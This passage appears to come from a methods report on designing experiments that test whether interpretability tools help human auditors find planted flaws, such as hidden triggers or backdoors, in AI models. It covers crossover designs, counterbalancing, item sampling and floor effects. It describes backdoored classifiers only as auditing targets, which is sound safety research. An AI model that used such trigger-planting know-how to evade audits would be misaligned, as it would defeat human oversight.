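Only LIME's 11.3-point gain was statistically significant (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20 points). When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by kind of test instead, the prototype method improved predictions for edited cases by 9.5 points (interval about 1 to 18). Two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

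Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, because the cases were the same in both rounds. However, the students had also studied the examples twice and answered every question twice. A group that went through both rounds without explanations would have shown the effect of this repetition. It may have improved the students' answers, or it may have tired them and hidden a real benefit from the explanations.

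The researchers considered regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low scores to rise on a second attempt. It is unlikely to explain the largest improvements, which came from groups that had started above the average or very close to it. Some students also found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a later study that alternated training with testing to make remembering easier.

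A fixed order works well for testing whether the tool catches flaws that reviewers missed on a first look. The laboratory could have all reviewers examine the models unaided, then have half of them look again with the tool and half without it. If every reviewer used the tool the second time, the laboratory would also credit it with flaws they would have found anyway in another 30 minutes.

### Radiologists reading the same scans twice

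Companies that make software for marking suspicious areas on medical scans have to show that it helps doctors. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), recommends how to do this. If doctors will see the marks only after reading the scan themselves, a study can use a sequential design, in which they give an opinion, see the marks and read the scan again. If the marks will be available from the start, doctors should read each scan with and without them in separate sessions. The guidance recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that doctors don't remember the scans. It also recommends randomly assigning doctors, scans and reading conditions.

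The pause helps doctors forget particular scans, but it doesn't make them forget skills they have learned from the software. Such learning probably matters less in radiology than in flaw-finding, because experienced radiologists have already read thousands of scans and the software marks the screen without explaining why.

Several studies from 2026 gave every reader the conditions in the same order. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, six radiologists read every case unaided, then reread them all with AI two weeks later. They were faster with the AI, but some of the gain could have come from practice. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays first with marks and then, at least two weeks later, without them, so any practice effect would have made the marks look less helpful.

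*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* also describes a fixed order, despite its title. Five cardiologists read 100 heart scans unaided and then 100 with AI. The researchers gave them no information about the AI until the switch, which kept the AI from influencing the unaided readings. But because the order was fixed, the study could not separate the AI's effect from the effect of practice.

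Other studies handled only some of these problems. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* balanced the order for its three radiologists, but had no formal washout between the two readings of each X-ray. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read every X-ray four times, in two sessions a month apart. In each session, they read it first unaided and then with one of two versions of the software. The researchers randomised the order of the two versions, but acknowledge that they did not control statistically for repeated exposure or for the unaided reading always coming first.

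### Four effects instead of one

All these designs treat the tool effect as a single number. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, replace it with four, because people may use an algorithm differently the tenth time than the first. They have in mind someone like a doctor, who makes a series of decisions and may see an algorithm's recommendation for each. At any point in the series, they compare people with different histories. In the running example, the second block gives:

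| Effect | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Having had the tool all along, against never having had it | 60 − 34 = 26 points |
| Immediate | Getting the tool for the first time now, against never having had it | 54 − 34 = 20 points |
| Habituation | Having had the tool all along, against getting it for the first time now | 60 − 54 = 6 points |
| Skilling | Losing the tool now after having had it all along, against never having had it | 42 − 34 = 8 points |

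Three of the effects are linked by an identity:

global = immediate + habituation

It always holds, because the result for people who get the tool for the first time now appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(all along − never) = (first time now − never) + (all along − first time now)

Here, 26 = 20 + 6. Splitting the global effect this way helps a laboratory decide what to do next. If the immediate effect is negative and habituation is positive, people need time to learn the tool, so they should train on practice cases before using it on real ones. If the immediate effect is positive and habituation is negative, the benefit fades with use. People may have come to accept whatever the tool suggests or begun to ignore it, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which.

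A negative skilling effect means that people who lose the tool do worse than if they had never had it. This defines the common worry that AI makes people worse at their jobs. The effect in the example is positive, which means that people learned something from using the tool.

Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026. Every trial included people who used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 (19%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or persisted after people lost access. An AI research assistant found the papers and extracted the data, and one of the researchers checked and corrected the entries. She changed 36 entries on this question alone, some from yes to no and others from no to yes, so the exact count depends on one person's judgement. Even if the count were off by 20, most trials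 did not examine this question.

### Taking the tool away from some people

A study needs four groups to measure all four effects:

AA: tool → tool

AB: tool → unaided

BA: unaided → tool

BB: unaided → unaided

This is Balaam's design, proposed in 1968. It extends the ordinary crossover with two groups that never switch. Each effect in the table is a difference between two groups in the second block.

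This design gives less precise estimates. If the laboratory divides its 24 reviewers equally, each comparison is between two groups of six. If scores vary as much as in the last section, each estimated effect has a standard error of about 16 points, twice the 8-point skilling effect in the example. The laboratory would need about 190 reviewers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

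Unequal groups are slightly better than equal ones, because reviewers who never get the tool serve as the comparison for three of the effects, while those who lose it help estimate only one. Wang and Baiocchi derive group sizes that minimize the worst-case total error across the four effects. With two blocks, each group's size is proportional to the square root of the number of effects it helps estimate. For 24 reviewers, this means about eight in BB, six each in AA and BA, and four in AB.

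For longer studies, Wang and Baiocchi propose the stepped double wedge. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, groups start a treatment at different times, so a chart of who has it looks like a staircase. The double wedge adds groups that begin with the treatment and stop at different times. With three blocks, it looks like this:

| Group | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Tool | Tool | Tool |
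| Stop at 3 | Tool | Tool | Unaided |
| Stop at 2 | Tool | Unaided | Unaided |
| Start at 2 | Unaided | Tool | Tool |
| Start at 3 | Unaided | Unaided | Tool |
| Never | Unaided | Unaided | Unaided |

In the third block, the skilling effect is the "stop at 3" group's result minus the "never" group's, and the immediate effect is the "start at 3" group's result minus the "never" group's. In the second block, the "always" and "stop at 3" groups have had the same experience, so researchers can combine them. With two blocks, the double wedge is identical to Balaam's design. Each extra block adds two groups, so a small study soon has very few participants in each.

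Another approach is to keep the two groups of the ordinary crossover and give everyone a third block. Jiang and Chinchilli (2026), in *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials*, explain that repeating the last condition creates a design in which each treatment follows every treatment, including itself, equally often:

half of the reviewers: tool → unaided → unaided

the other half: unaided → tool → tool

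Researchers can then estimate a separate carryover for each treatment while still comparing people with themselves. The standard model, however, assumes that a treatment affects only the block immediately after it, and lessons about flaws may last longer. Suppose that every block with the tool permanently adds 12 points to a reviewer's later find rate, and every unaided block permanently adds 4:

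| Group | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool first | 50% | 42% | 46% |
| Unaided first | 30% | 54% | 66% |
| Difference | 20 | −12 | −20 |

The analysis takes half of the gap between the first difference and the average of the other two:

tool effect = (20 − (−16)) ÷ 2 = 18 points

The true effect is 20 points, and the two-block crossover gave 16. Adding a third block removes only half of that 4-point bias, and it requires two more hours per reviewer and another set of flawed models. If the lessons had faded after one block, the three-block estimate would have been exactly right.

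### A coin toss for every item

Instead of assigning whole blocks, researchers can decide at random for each item whether the participant gets the tool. One reviewer's sequence might be:

tool, unaided, unaided, tool, unaided, tool, tool, unaided

When a study mixes assisted and unassisted decisions, practice and fatigue affect both conditions about equally, and each participant can be compared with themselves. Among the trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review, 52 randomised individual decisions, and 46 of those mixed the two conditions freely.

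The best-known example is a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, though it tested a productivity tool rather than an oversight tool. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. The programmers listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A computerised coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

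Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed that it had cut it by 20%. In the raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but by the programmers' own forecasts those tasks happened to be slightly harder. Using their forecasts of how long tasks would take without AI as a covariate reduced the estimate to 19%. These forecasts were a good covariate because the programmers made them before the coin toss.

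Becker and colleagues checked whether learning had distorted their result. Excluding up to the first eight AI tasks that each programmer did made little difference, so a lack of basic skill with the tools probably didn't cause the result. They could not rule out an order effect, because programmers chose when to do each task after finding out whether they could use AI for it. They also note that if people's unaided skills decline as they rely on AI, the AI will appear to help more than it does.

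METR began repeating the study in August 2025 but had problems with the design. METR (2026) reports that more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse.

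Returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no change. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the study were those expected to benefit most from AI.

METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, which might persuade more people to follow the rules. It also suggests assigning each programmer to work either always or never with AI. This would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but it would put off even more programmers and be less precise. Researchers could also set the task themselves. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) did this with 96 Google engineers in *How much does AI impact development speed?* and found that engineers were about 21% faster with AI. Participants can't withhold work when the task is fixed, but the task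 may not resemble what they normally do. The laboratory in the running example already chooses the models, so its main risks are that reviewers who like the tool will decline to join or will give up early when working without it.

The problem Wang and Baiocchi identify would remain even with perfect compliance. In a study that tosses a coin for every item, people have the tool about half the time, so they develop weaker habits than people who always have it. Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time in a choice between two options, and people who always see its advice gradually become 20 percentage points more likely to follow it. Each point of extra agreement adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points of accuracy, so constant use eventually adds 12 points. If people who see advice on a random half of the decisions shift only half as much, their accuracy rises by 6 points. The study then underestimates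 the long-run global effect by 6 points, however many people take part.

A study overestimates how much an algorithm helps if people start to ignore it after seeing its mistakes, because they see fewer mistakes in the study than they would in daily use. If people gradually learn when to trust the advice, the study underestimates the benefit.

These calculations assume that seeing the advice doesn't change how people decide without it, which is unlikely for a tool that explains a model's behaviour. If what reviewers learn from the tool helps them equally with and without it, both find rates rise by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. In the running example, the estimate would stay at 20 points, which is the immediate effect, and the study would not measure what reviewers gain from longer use.

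A biased design can give a more accurate estimate than an unbiased but very imprecise one. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of people who increasingly follow an algorithm, the double wedge had the smaller typical error only with more than about 175 people when their behaviour changed strongly, and more than about 3,700 when it changed weakly. With 24 reviewers, tossing a coin for each model might well give the better estimate of the global effect, but it wouldn't measure the habituation or skilling effects.

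### How well the framework fits the search for flaws

Wang and Baiocchi designed their framework for an algorithm that recommends one option and a person who makes a discrete decision, such as whether to order a test. A reviewer looking for flaws asks questions for half an hour and writes down what seems wrong, often with no recommendation to follow. The formulas for the bias therefore don't apply directly, because they depend on how often people agree with the algorithm. The definitions of the four effects still apply, since they need only an outcome for people with different histories, and the find rate can be that outcome.

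The framework also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout. A tool that answers questions in plain English gives different information to different reviewers, and those who have learned to ask better questions will get more from it. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that many language-model tools fall outside their setting for reasons like these.

The number of past uses may also be a poor measure of experience. A doctor probably learns little from a fiftieth routine case, but a reviewer who finds a single hidden trigger can come to approach every later model differently. Two reviewers who have used the tool on the same four models may therefore have learned very different amounts.

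Finally, the framework assumes that participants don't influence each other. Auditors at the same laboratory may discuss their findings, and one remark about hidden triggers could teach those without the tool the main thing they would have learned from it. The laboratory can ask auditors not to discuss the study until it ends, or put everyone on a team in the same condition, which requires more teams.

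### Matching the design to the question

Sometimes lasting learning is the benefit a laboratory wants. It may hope that a few sessions with the tool will make reviewers better at examining models for which the tool isn't available. Carryover is then the result to measure, and two groups are enough:

half of the reviewers: tool → unaided

the other half: unaided → unaided

The first block measures how much the tool helps while people have it (50% − 30% = 20 points), and the second measures the gain they keep without it (42% − 34% = 8 points). With 12 reviewers in each group, the standard error is about 11 points in either block, so the study would still need far more people to detect an 8-point gain. Waiting a few weeks before the second block would show whether the learning lasts.

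| Question | Design | Main price |
|---|---|---|
| How many more flaws do people find if they always have the tool? | Parallel groups, with both blocks in the same condition | More reviewers than a crossover |
| How much does the tool help, when a pretest predicts later scores well? | Parallel groups with an unaided pretest as a covariate | Time spent on the pretest |
| Does the tool catch what a first look missed? | Everyone unaided, then a second look at the same models, with the tool for half and without it for the rest | No evidence about using the tool from the start |
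| How much does a tool help if it teaches people very little? | Two-period crossover | Bias if the carryover is unequal after all |
| How much does such a tool help on many short items? | A coin toss for each item | Bias if reliance changes, and people may avoid unaided items |
| How much does the tool help if its lessons fade quickly? | Crossover with a third block | A longer study, and bias if the lessons last |
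| Does the benefit grow or fade with use, and what remains without the tool? | Balaam's design, or the stepped double wedge for longer studies | Many small groups and imprecise estimates |
| Does the tool make people better at finding flaws without it? | Tool or no tool first, then everyone unaided | No evidence about long-term use of the tool |

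## Keeping task difficulty apart from the effect of the tool

Patients in a crossover drug trial have the same illness in both periods, but reviewers need new models in each block, and flaws are harder to find in some models than in others. If the easier models happen to be paired with the tool, the tool will look more helpful than it is.

Suppose that set 1 is 15 points easier than set 2, and that the averages over all eight models are still 50% with the tool and 30% without it. The true find rates are then:

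| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| Set 2 | 42.5% | 22.5% |

The tool adds 20 points on either set. But if every reviewer uses it on set 1 and works unaided on set 2, the laboratory will compare 57.5% with 22.5% and report an effect of 35 points. If the sets were swapped, it would report 5 points. Randomising which condition comes first doesn't help, because reviewers use the tool on set 1 in both orders.

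A parallel-group study can keep task difficulty separate from the tool's effect by having both groups examine all eight models. A crossover study has to vary which set of models participants examine with the tool, as well as whether they use the tool first or second.

### Four groups

The laboratory can divide its 24 reviewers at random into four groups of six, one for each combination of order and set. If practice adds 10 points in the second block and nothing else carries over, the expected results are:

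| Group | First block | Second block | With tool − without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool, set 1: 57.5% | Unaided, set 2: 32.5% | 25 points |
| 2 | Tool, set 2: 42.5% | Unaided, set 1: 47.5% | −5 points |
| 3 | Unaided, set 1: 37.5% | Tool, set 2: 52.5% | 15 points |
| 4 | Unaided, set 2: 22.5% | Tool, set 1: 67.5% | 45 points |

No group gives the right answer by itself, but the average of the four is 20 points. If the set difference is set 1's find rate minus set 2's, then

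group 1: tool effect − period effect + set difference

group 2: tool effect − period effect − set difference

group 3: tool effect + period effect − set difference

group 4: tool effect + period effect + set difference

The period effect and the set difference each appear twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so they cancel when we add the four lines. Dividing the sum by four gives the tool effect.

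Groups 1 and 3 alone would also average 20 points. Both groups review set 1 first, so the difference between the sets behaves like part of the period effect and cancels with it. But the laboratory couldn't tell whether reviewers had improved with practice or the second set of models was easier. With all four groups, it can estimate both effects without extra reviewers.

### What the four groups don't cancel

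The tool may suit one set better than the other. If it adds 35 points on set 1 and 5 on set 2, the four groups still give an average effect of 20 points, which is correct for these eight models but doesn't match the effect on either set. The average would also change with a different mix of models. *Addressing combinatorial experiments and scarcity of subjects* (Massacci, Papotti and Paramitha, 2024) recommends that researchers in this position stop treating the sets as interchangeable and study the difference between them as a separate question.

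Reviewers may also learn more from one set than from the other. This doesn't bias the estimate if they learn as much without the tool as with it, because equal carryover cancels. It does if the tool helps them learn more. Suppose that set 1 contains hidden triggers, which add 12 points to later work if reviewers saw them with the tool and 4 points if they saw them without it, while set 2 adds 4 points either way. Averaged over the two sets, carryover is then 8 points with the tool and 4 without it, so the estimate is 20 − (8 − 4) ÷ 2 = 18 points.

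### Measuring difficulty beforehand

Even when a difference in difficulty between task sets cancels out on average, it can make the result less precise. Massacci and colleagues show that pooling the scores from two equally large sets increases the variance by a quarter of the squared difference between the sets' average scores. Accounting for the task set in the analysis removes this extra variance, but it's still better to start with sets that are about equally hard.

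The obvious measure of difficulty is the share of pilot reviewers who find each flaw without the tool. These reviewers then know the answers and can't take part in the main study, so a laboratory with few auditors can spare only a few for the pilot. If three out of ten find a flaw, the estimated find rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60%. Averaging over a whole set makes the estimate more precise, but even with ten people working through all eight models, the estimated gap in find rates between the sets has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The pilot could easily miss a true gap of 15 points, so it can't replace the four groups.

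Pilot find rates also depend on who took part. If experienced auditors try one model and students try another, the auditors' model will look easier than it is. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, deals with this by estimating people's skill and the items' difficulty together. Its one-parameter version, also known as the Rasch model, is

probability of finding the flaw = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

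Here θ (theta) is the reviewer's skill, b is the flaw's difficulty on the same scale, and e is about 2.718. A reviewer whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of finding the flaw. One unit more skill raises the chance to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%. As long as the auditors and the students examine some of the same models, researchers can use the formula to place all the flaws on one scale.

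The model assumes that skill matters equally for every flaw, which is wrong if people find one of them mostly by luck. It also can't make up for a small pilot. If three out of ten people found a flaw, the estimate of its difficulty has a standard error of about 0.7 units, which is as imprecise as the interval from 11% to 60%.

The formula is useful for another reason, though. Suppose that the tool helps exactly as much as 0.85 units of extra skill, whatever the flaw:

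| Find rate without the tool | Find rate with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 11 points |
| 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| 80% | 90% | 10 points |

When its effect is measured in percentage points, the tool seems to work best on flaws of medium difficulty, although it helps equally with all of them. So before the laboratory concludes that the tool works better on hidden triggers than on hidden objectives, it should check that both were about equally hard to find without the tool.

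Matching the models in pairs makes the sets more alike in difficulty from the start. Suppose that 20 pilot reviewers find the eight flaws at rates of 10%, 15%, 25%, 30%, 30%, 35%, 45% and 50%. An unlucky random split could put the four hardest together, leaving a gap of 20 percentage points between the sets' average rates. If the laboratory instead pairs models with adjacent rates and tosses a coin to decide which of each pair goes into set 1, the pilot averages can't differ by more than 5 points. The true gap may be larger because the pilot rates are uncertain.

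If the sets are also matched on the kind of flaw, with one hidden trigger in each, a reviewer who finds the first trigger will then look for the second. Massacci and colleagues describe this as an unavoidable trade-off. The sets must differ enough that what people learn on one is of little use on the other, yet be similar enough that the tool has about the same effect on both. For most interpretability tools, I expect the first requirement to be harder to meet.

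Choosing only flaws of similar difficulty also limits how far a study's results generalise. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) point out in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that psychologists who edit photographs of faces to remove facial hair get more precise results, but can't generalise them to unedited faces. Similarly, a study that drops every unusually hard flaw can't support claims about hard flaws.

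### Three or more tools

With three conditions, such as no tool and two rival tools, there are six possible orders of the conditions and six of the item sets, which would make 36 groups. A Latin square, a grid in which each condition appears once in every row and once in every column, needs only three:

| Group | First block, set 1 | Second block, set 2 | Third block, set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No tool | Tool A | Tool B |
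| 2 | Tool A | Tool B | No tool |
| 3 | Tool B | No tool | Tool A |

Each condition is used once with each set and once in each position, so differences between sets and between periods cancel. But tool A immediately follows unaided work in two groups and never immediately follows tool B. If people learn a lot from using tool B, the results for tool A never include the immediate benefit. Adding three groups with the rows reversed fixes this, because each condition then immediately follows each of the others equally often. The 24 reviewers would be split into six groups of four.

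Massacci and colleagues propose a longer version in which each participant goes through the conditions twice, the second time in reverse:

no tool → tool A → tool B → tool B → tool A → no tool

Six groups cover the six possible starting orders, and each participant needs six different items. If practice improves performance by the same amount with every item, its effect cancels out within each participant. The comparison is still biased if participants learn something from one tool that they don't learn from another. In that case, the researchers suggest a follow-up in which some people use only one tool and others use only the other.

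### Experiments with many configurations

Researchers sometimes want to vary several things at once. Massacci and colleagues give the example of people checking an AI's warnings about security flaws in code, with three kinds of AI model, three kinds of explanation (none, one made without looking inside the model, and one that uses its internals) and three kinds of security flaw. Testing every combination takes 27 configurations, so if 100 participants each saw one, each configuration would have only three or four people.

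An orthogonal design tests a selection in which every pair of settings still occurs equally often. Here nine configurations are enough, with about 11 people in each:

| | No explanation | Without internals | With internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based model | Cross-site scripting | SQL injection | Denial of service |
| Graph-based model | SQL injection | Denial of service | Cross-site scripting |
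| Deep-learning model | Denial of service | Cross-site scripting | SQL injection |

The cells show the kind of security flaw and form another Latin square, so each kind of explanation appears once with each kind of model and once with each kind of flaw.

The design can't properly measure effects that depend on three settings together. In another invented example from the same paper, participants find about ten vulnerable lines in every configuration except those that combine a shortened file, a particular type of flaw and a particular source of code, where they find only one. The reduced design includes only one of these exceptional configurations, and its results look like several two-way effects. Massacci and colleagues consider such cases rare and recommend a further trial when several two-way effects appear together.

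In the table, participants never see an explanation with the token-based model's warnings about cross-site scripting. If those warnings happen to be easy to judge, their easiness will be mistaken for a benefit of omitting the explanation, the same mistake as always using the tool on set 1. Orthogonal designs are safer for choices about the tool itself, such as the length of its descriptions, the number of examples it shows and the length of the lesson, because the laboratory can then rotate the same items through all nine versions.

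### From these models to other models

Counterbalancing gives a fair comparison on the eight models in the study, but the laboratory wants to use its tool on other models. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that language researchers were overlooking the same step from the items they studied to other items. Suppose they use 20 nouns and 20 verbs to find out whether people remember nouns better. The usual analysis tests only whether new participants would show the same difference on the same 40 words, yet the researchers go on to claim that it holds for other nouns and verbs. To support that claim, the analysis must treat the words as a sample from a larger population, just as it treats the participants.

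Ignoring this can produce many false findings. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments and found that in extreme cases, analyses that ignored one source of variation gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended, or at least half the time with the usual 5% threshold. Some researchers run one analysis across participants and another across items, but *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* warns that this doesn't keep the error rate at its intended level either.

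Jeroen Raaijmakers and colleagues replied to Clark in 1999. According to a summary by Schuurman (2011), they argued that the analysis across participants is sufficient if researchers have carefully matched or counterbalanced their items. For the laboratory's purpose, this is only half right, as a formula from Judd and colleagues makes clear. When each reviewer examines every model once, half of them with the tool, and the models swap conditions between reviewers, the variance of the estimated tool effect is the sum of three terms:

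variance of the tool effect between reviewers ÷ number of reviewers

variance of the tool effect between models ÷ number of models

4 × remaining variance ÷ number of searches

Counterbalancing removes differences in model difficulty from the standard error of the estimated tool effect, but it doesn't remove variation in how much the tool helps on each model. Only adding more models reduces that variation's contribution. If the tool effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 20 points, this variation contributes 20 points to the standard error with one model and about 7 points (20 ÷ √8) with eight, however many reviewers take part.

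Many of the studies in earlier sections tested too few models to show whether their results hold for others. Adebayo and colleagues showed their 54 testers one classifier for each kind of bug. Their results for the classifier that relied on backgrounds may hold for other classifiers with the same bug, but adding testers would not have shown whether they do. With one model per kind of bug, researchers can't estimate how much the tool's effect varies between models with the same bug. Khanna and colleagues' ten faults all came from one AI losing one game. Hase and Bansal used many film reviews and personal records but only two models, so it is safer to generalise their results to new cases than to new models.

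In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn and two colleagues (2025) dispute the whole approach. They argue that researchers should choose items to make sure an effect has the cause they think it has, not to represent all the items they might have used. Five to ten well-chosen items can then be plenty, and the results for each item matter more than the average.

He reanalysed a study in which people judged whether it was acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing. On average, they found it more acceptable when the wrongdoing was intentional, but nearly half of the 20 scenarios showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a scenario about a man who had cut himself on purpose, where people may have wanted him helped rather than punished.

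The laboratory should plot the tool effect for each of its eight models, because a large effect on one of them may have a mundane explanation, such as a tool description that happens to repeat the engineers' wording of the flaw. To decide whether to adopt the tool, it also needs to know about models outside the study, so it can't set Clark's question aside. Its own engineers chose and built the eight models, so they aren't a random sample, even if the analysis treats them as a sample. A repeat of the study should therefore use new flaws in new models, in line with the advice in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*. Using new reviewers with the same eight models would only reproduce whatever was peculiar to those models.

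## Floors and ceilings: when the measure cannot show a difference

Even a study that perfectly balances its conditions, orders and models can fail to show that a tool is useful if the flaws are so hard that almost nobody finds them or so easy that almost everybody does. *Floor and ceiling effects* (Haqiqatkhah, 2025) describes how scores can cluster near a measure's lower or upper limit. A find rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a tool has little room to make a visible difference near either end.

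We can work out how little from the odds of finding a flaw, which are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it. In the running example, the tool raises the find rate from 30% to 50%, and so raises the odds from 30 ÷ 70 = 0.43 to 50 ÷ 50 = 1. The odds ratio is 1 ÷ 0.43, or about 2.3. Suppose the tool has the same odds ratio for a flaw that only 2% of reviewers find unaided:

odds without the tool: 2 ÷ 98 = 0.0204

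odds with the tool: 0.0204 × 2.33 = 0.0476

find rate with the tool: 0.0476 ÷ 1.0476 = 4.5%

The table shows what this means for the 96 searches in each condition:

| Find rate without the tool | Find rate with it | Expected finds without the tool | Expected finds with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.5% | 2 | 4 |
| 30% | 50% | 29 | 48 |
| 95% | 98% | 91 | 94 |

The laboratory would probably notice 19 extra finds, but two or three could easily be luck. To detect the tool's effect with the same reliability, it would need roughly eight times as many searches at either extreme as in the middle.

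According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models had about four times the odds of answering biology questions correctly as novices with only the internet. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. From a baseline of 30%, the same odds ratio would have raised accuracy to about 64%.

### False interactions

Floors and ceilings also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose novices find 30% of flaws unaided and experts find 90%, and the tool multiplies the odds of finding a flaw by 2.3 for both groups. Novices then rise to 50% and experts to 95.5%. In percentage points, the tool seems to help novices almost four times as much, and the laboratory might conclude that experts gain little from it. Statisticians call this pattern, in which the tool's effect depends on the group, an interaction.

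A tool that works best on hard flaws can seem to work best on easier ones when its effect is measured in percentage points. Suppose a tool multiplies the odds of finding a flaw by 4 for flaws that reviewers find 2% of the time without it, and by 2.3 for flaws they find 30% of the time. The gains would be about 5.5 and 20 percentage points, respectively.

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with a 100-kilometre drive. Driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but driving at 70 instead of 60 saves only about 14, even though both are increases of 10 km/h. An interaction is "removable" if it can disappear when the scale is stretched or compressed unevenly, as converting speed to time does. If a tool helped novices but made experts worse, no such change of scale could make the two effects equal. That interaction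 would therefore be much stronger evidence that the groups respond differently.

Percentage points are still the right scale for some decisions. A laboratory with only a few copies of the tool may want to give them to the people who will find the most extra flaws, in this example the novices. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, warn that researchers with a vague theory of an interaction may run analyses that reliably give the wrong answer to their question. The laboratory should therefore choose the scale when it defines its estimand.

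The choice of regression model can also produce false interactions when an outcome is near its floor or ceiling. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, simulated yes-or-no outcomes that depended on two factors with no interaction in the odds. Ordinary linear regression, which works in percentage points, gave about the intended number of false positives when the outcome occurred half the time. When it occurred about 88% of the time, linear regression found far too many interactions, and larger samples made this worse. Logistic regression, which works with odds, kept to the intended error rate, partly because the simulated data came from a logistic model. Researchers testing a real tool can't be sure that it multiplies everyone's odds equally, so they should be suspicious of any interaction that appears on only one of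 the two scales.

### Correcting for guessing

Multiple-choice questions have a higher floor. On a question with eight options, people who know nothing are right 12.5% of the time on average. If k is the share of people who know the answer and everyone else guesses at random,

share correct = k + (1 − k) ÷ 8

Solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

k = (share correct − 1/8) ÷ (1 − 1/8)

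If 50% of people choose the right option, k = (50% − 12.5%) ÷ 87.5% ≈ 43%. Examiners often do the same calculation by subtracting a fraction of the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, as Frary (1988) explains in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*. With eight options the fraction is one seventh, so 50 right and 50 wrong answers give a score of 50 − 50 ÷ 7 ≈ 43.

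The formula assumes that people either know the answer or guess at random among all the options. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible". People who don't know the answer can often rule out at least one option. If everyone could eliminate six of the eight options and then guessed between the other two, 50% would be right, and the formula would give an estimate that 43% knew the answer, even though nobody did.

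The correction for guessing also does not recover the precision lost to guessing, because it multiplies the difference between conditions and its margin of error by the same factor. The loss is greatest near the floor. To detect a rise from 2% to 4.5% in the share of people who know the answer, a study with eight-option questions needs about five times as many answers as a study in which nobody can guess correctly.

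### Twelve planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) found a floor, some ceilings and non-random guessing in a single study, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 triggers in an image classifier, each causing a particular wrong label. Four were small patches pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley emoji that produced the label "bullfrog". Four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that produced "cicada". The other four were visual styles applied to the whole picture, such as a jellybean texture that made the classifier label a piggy bank "ruler".

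The patches worked on 92% to 98% of test images and the styles on 82% to 100%. The objects worked on only 31% to 43%, so the classifier had learned them least well, but they were not the hardest triggers for people to find.

The researchers then used nine methods to produce pictures of what might be causing each wrong label, without giving the methods any examples of the triggers. Four were versions of feature visualisation, which generates the synthetic images that Borowski and colleagues compared with photographs. Three made patches that fool the classifier when pasted into a photograph, two of them using an image generator. SNAFUE searched for natural photographs that resembled such patches, and TABOR came from earlier work on recovering planted triggers.

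Participants saw ten pictures for each trigger and chose which of eight options the pictures resembled. The wrong options were similar to the right one in colour or meaning. Nine surveys covered one method each and a tenth combined all nine, with 100 people in each survey. Nobody could take more than one survey, so what people learned from one method could not affect their answers about another. No group answered without pictures, so the only baseline is the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

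The table gives the average share of participants who chose the right trigger:

| Method | Patches | Objects | Styles | All 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 9% | 27% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation (four versions) | 11–62% | 7–45% | 6–18% | 12–37% |
| Patches made without an image generator | 48% | 25% | 18% | 30% |
| Patches made with one (two versions) | 42–51% | 71–80% | 12–13% | 42–47% |
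| SNAFUE | 29% | 77% | 10% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 81% | 8% | 49% |

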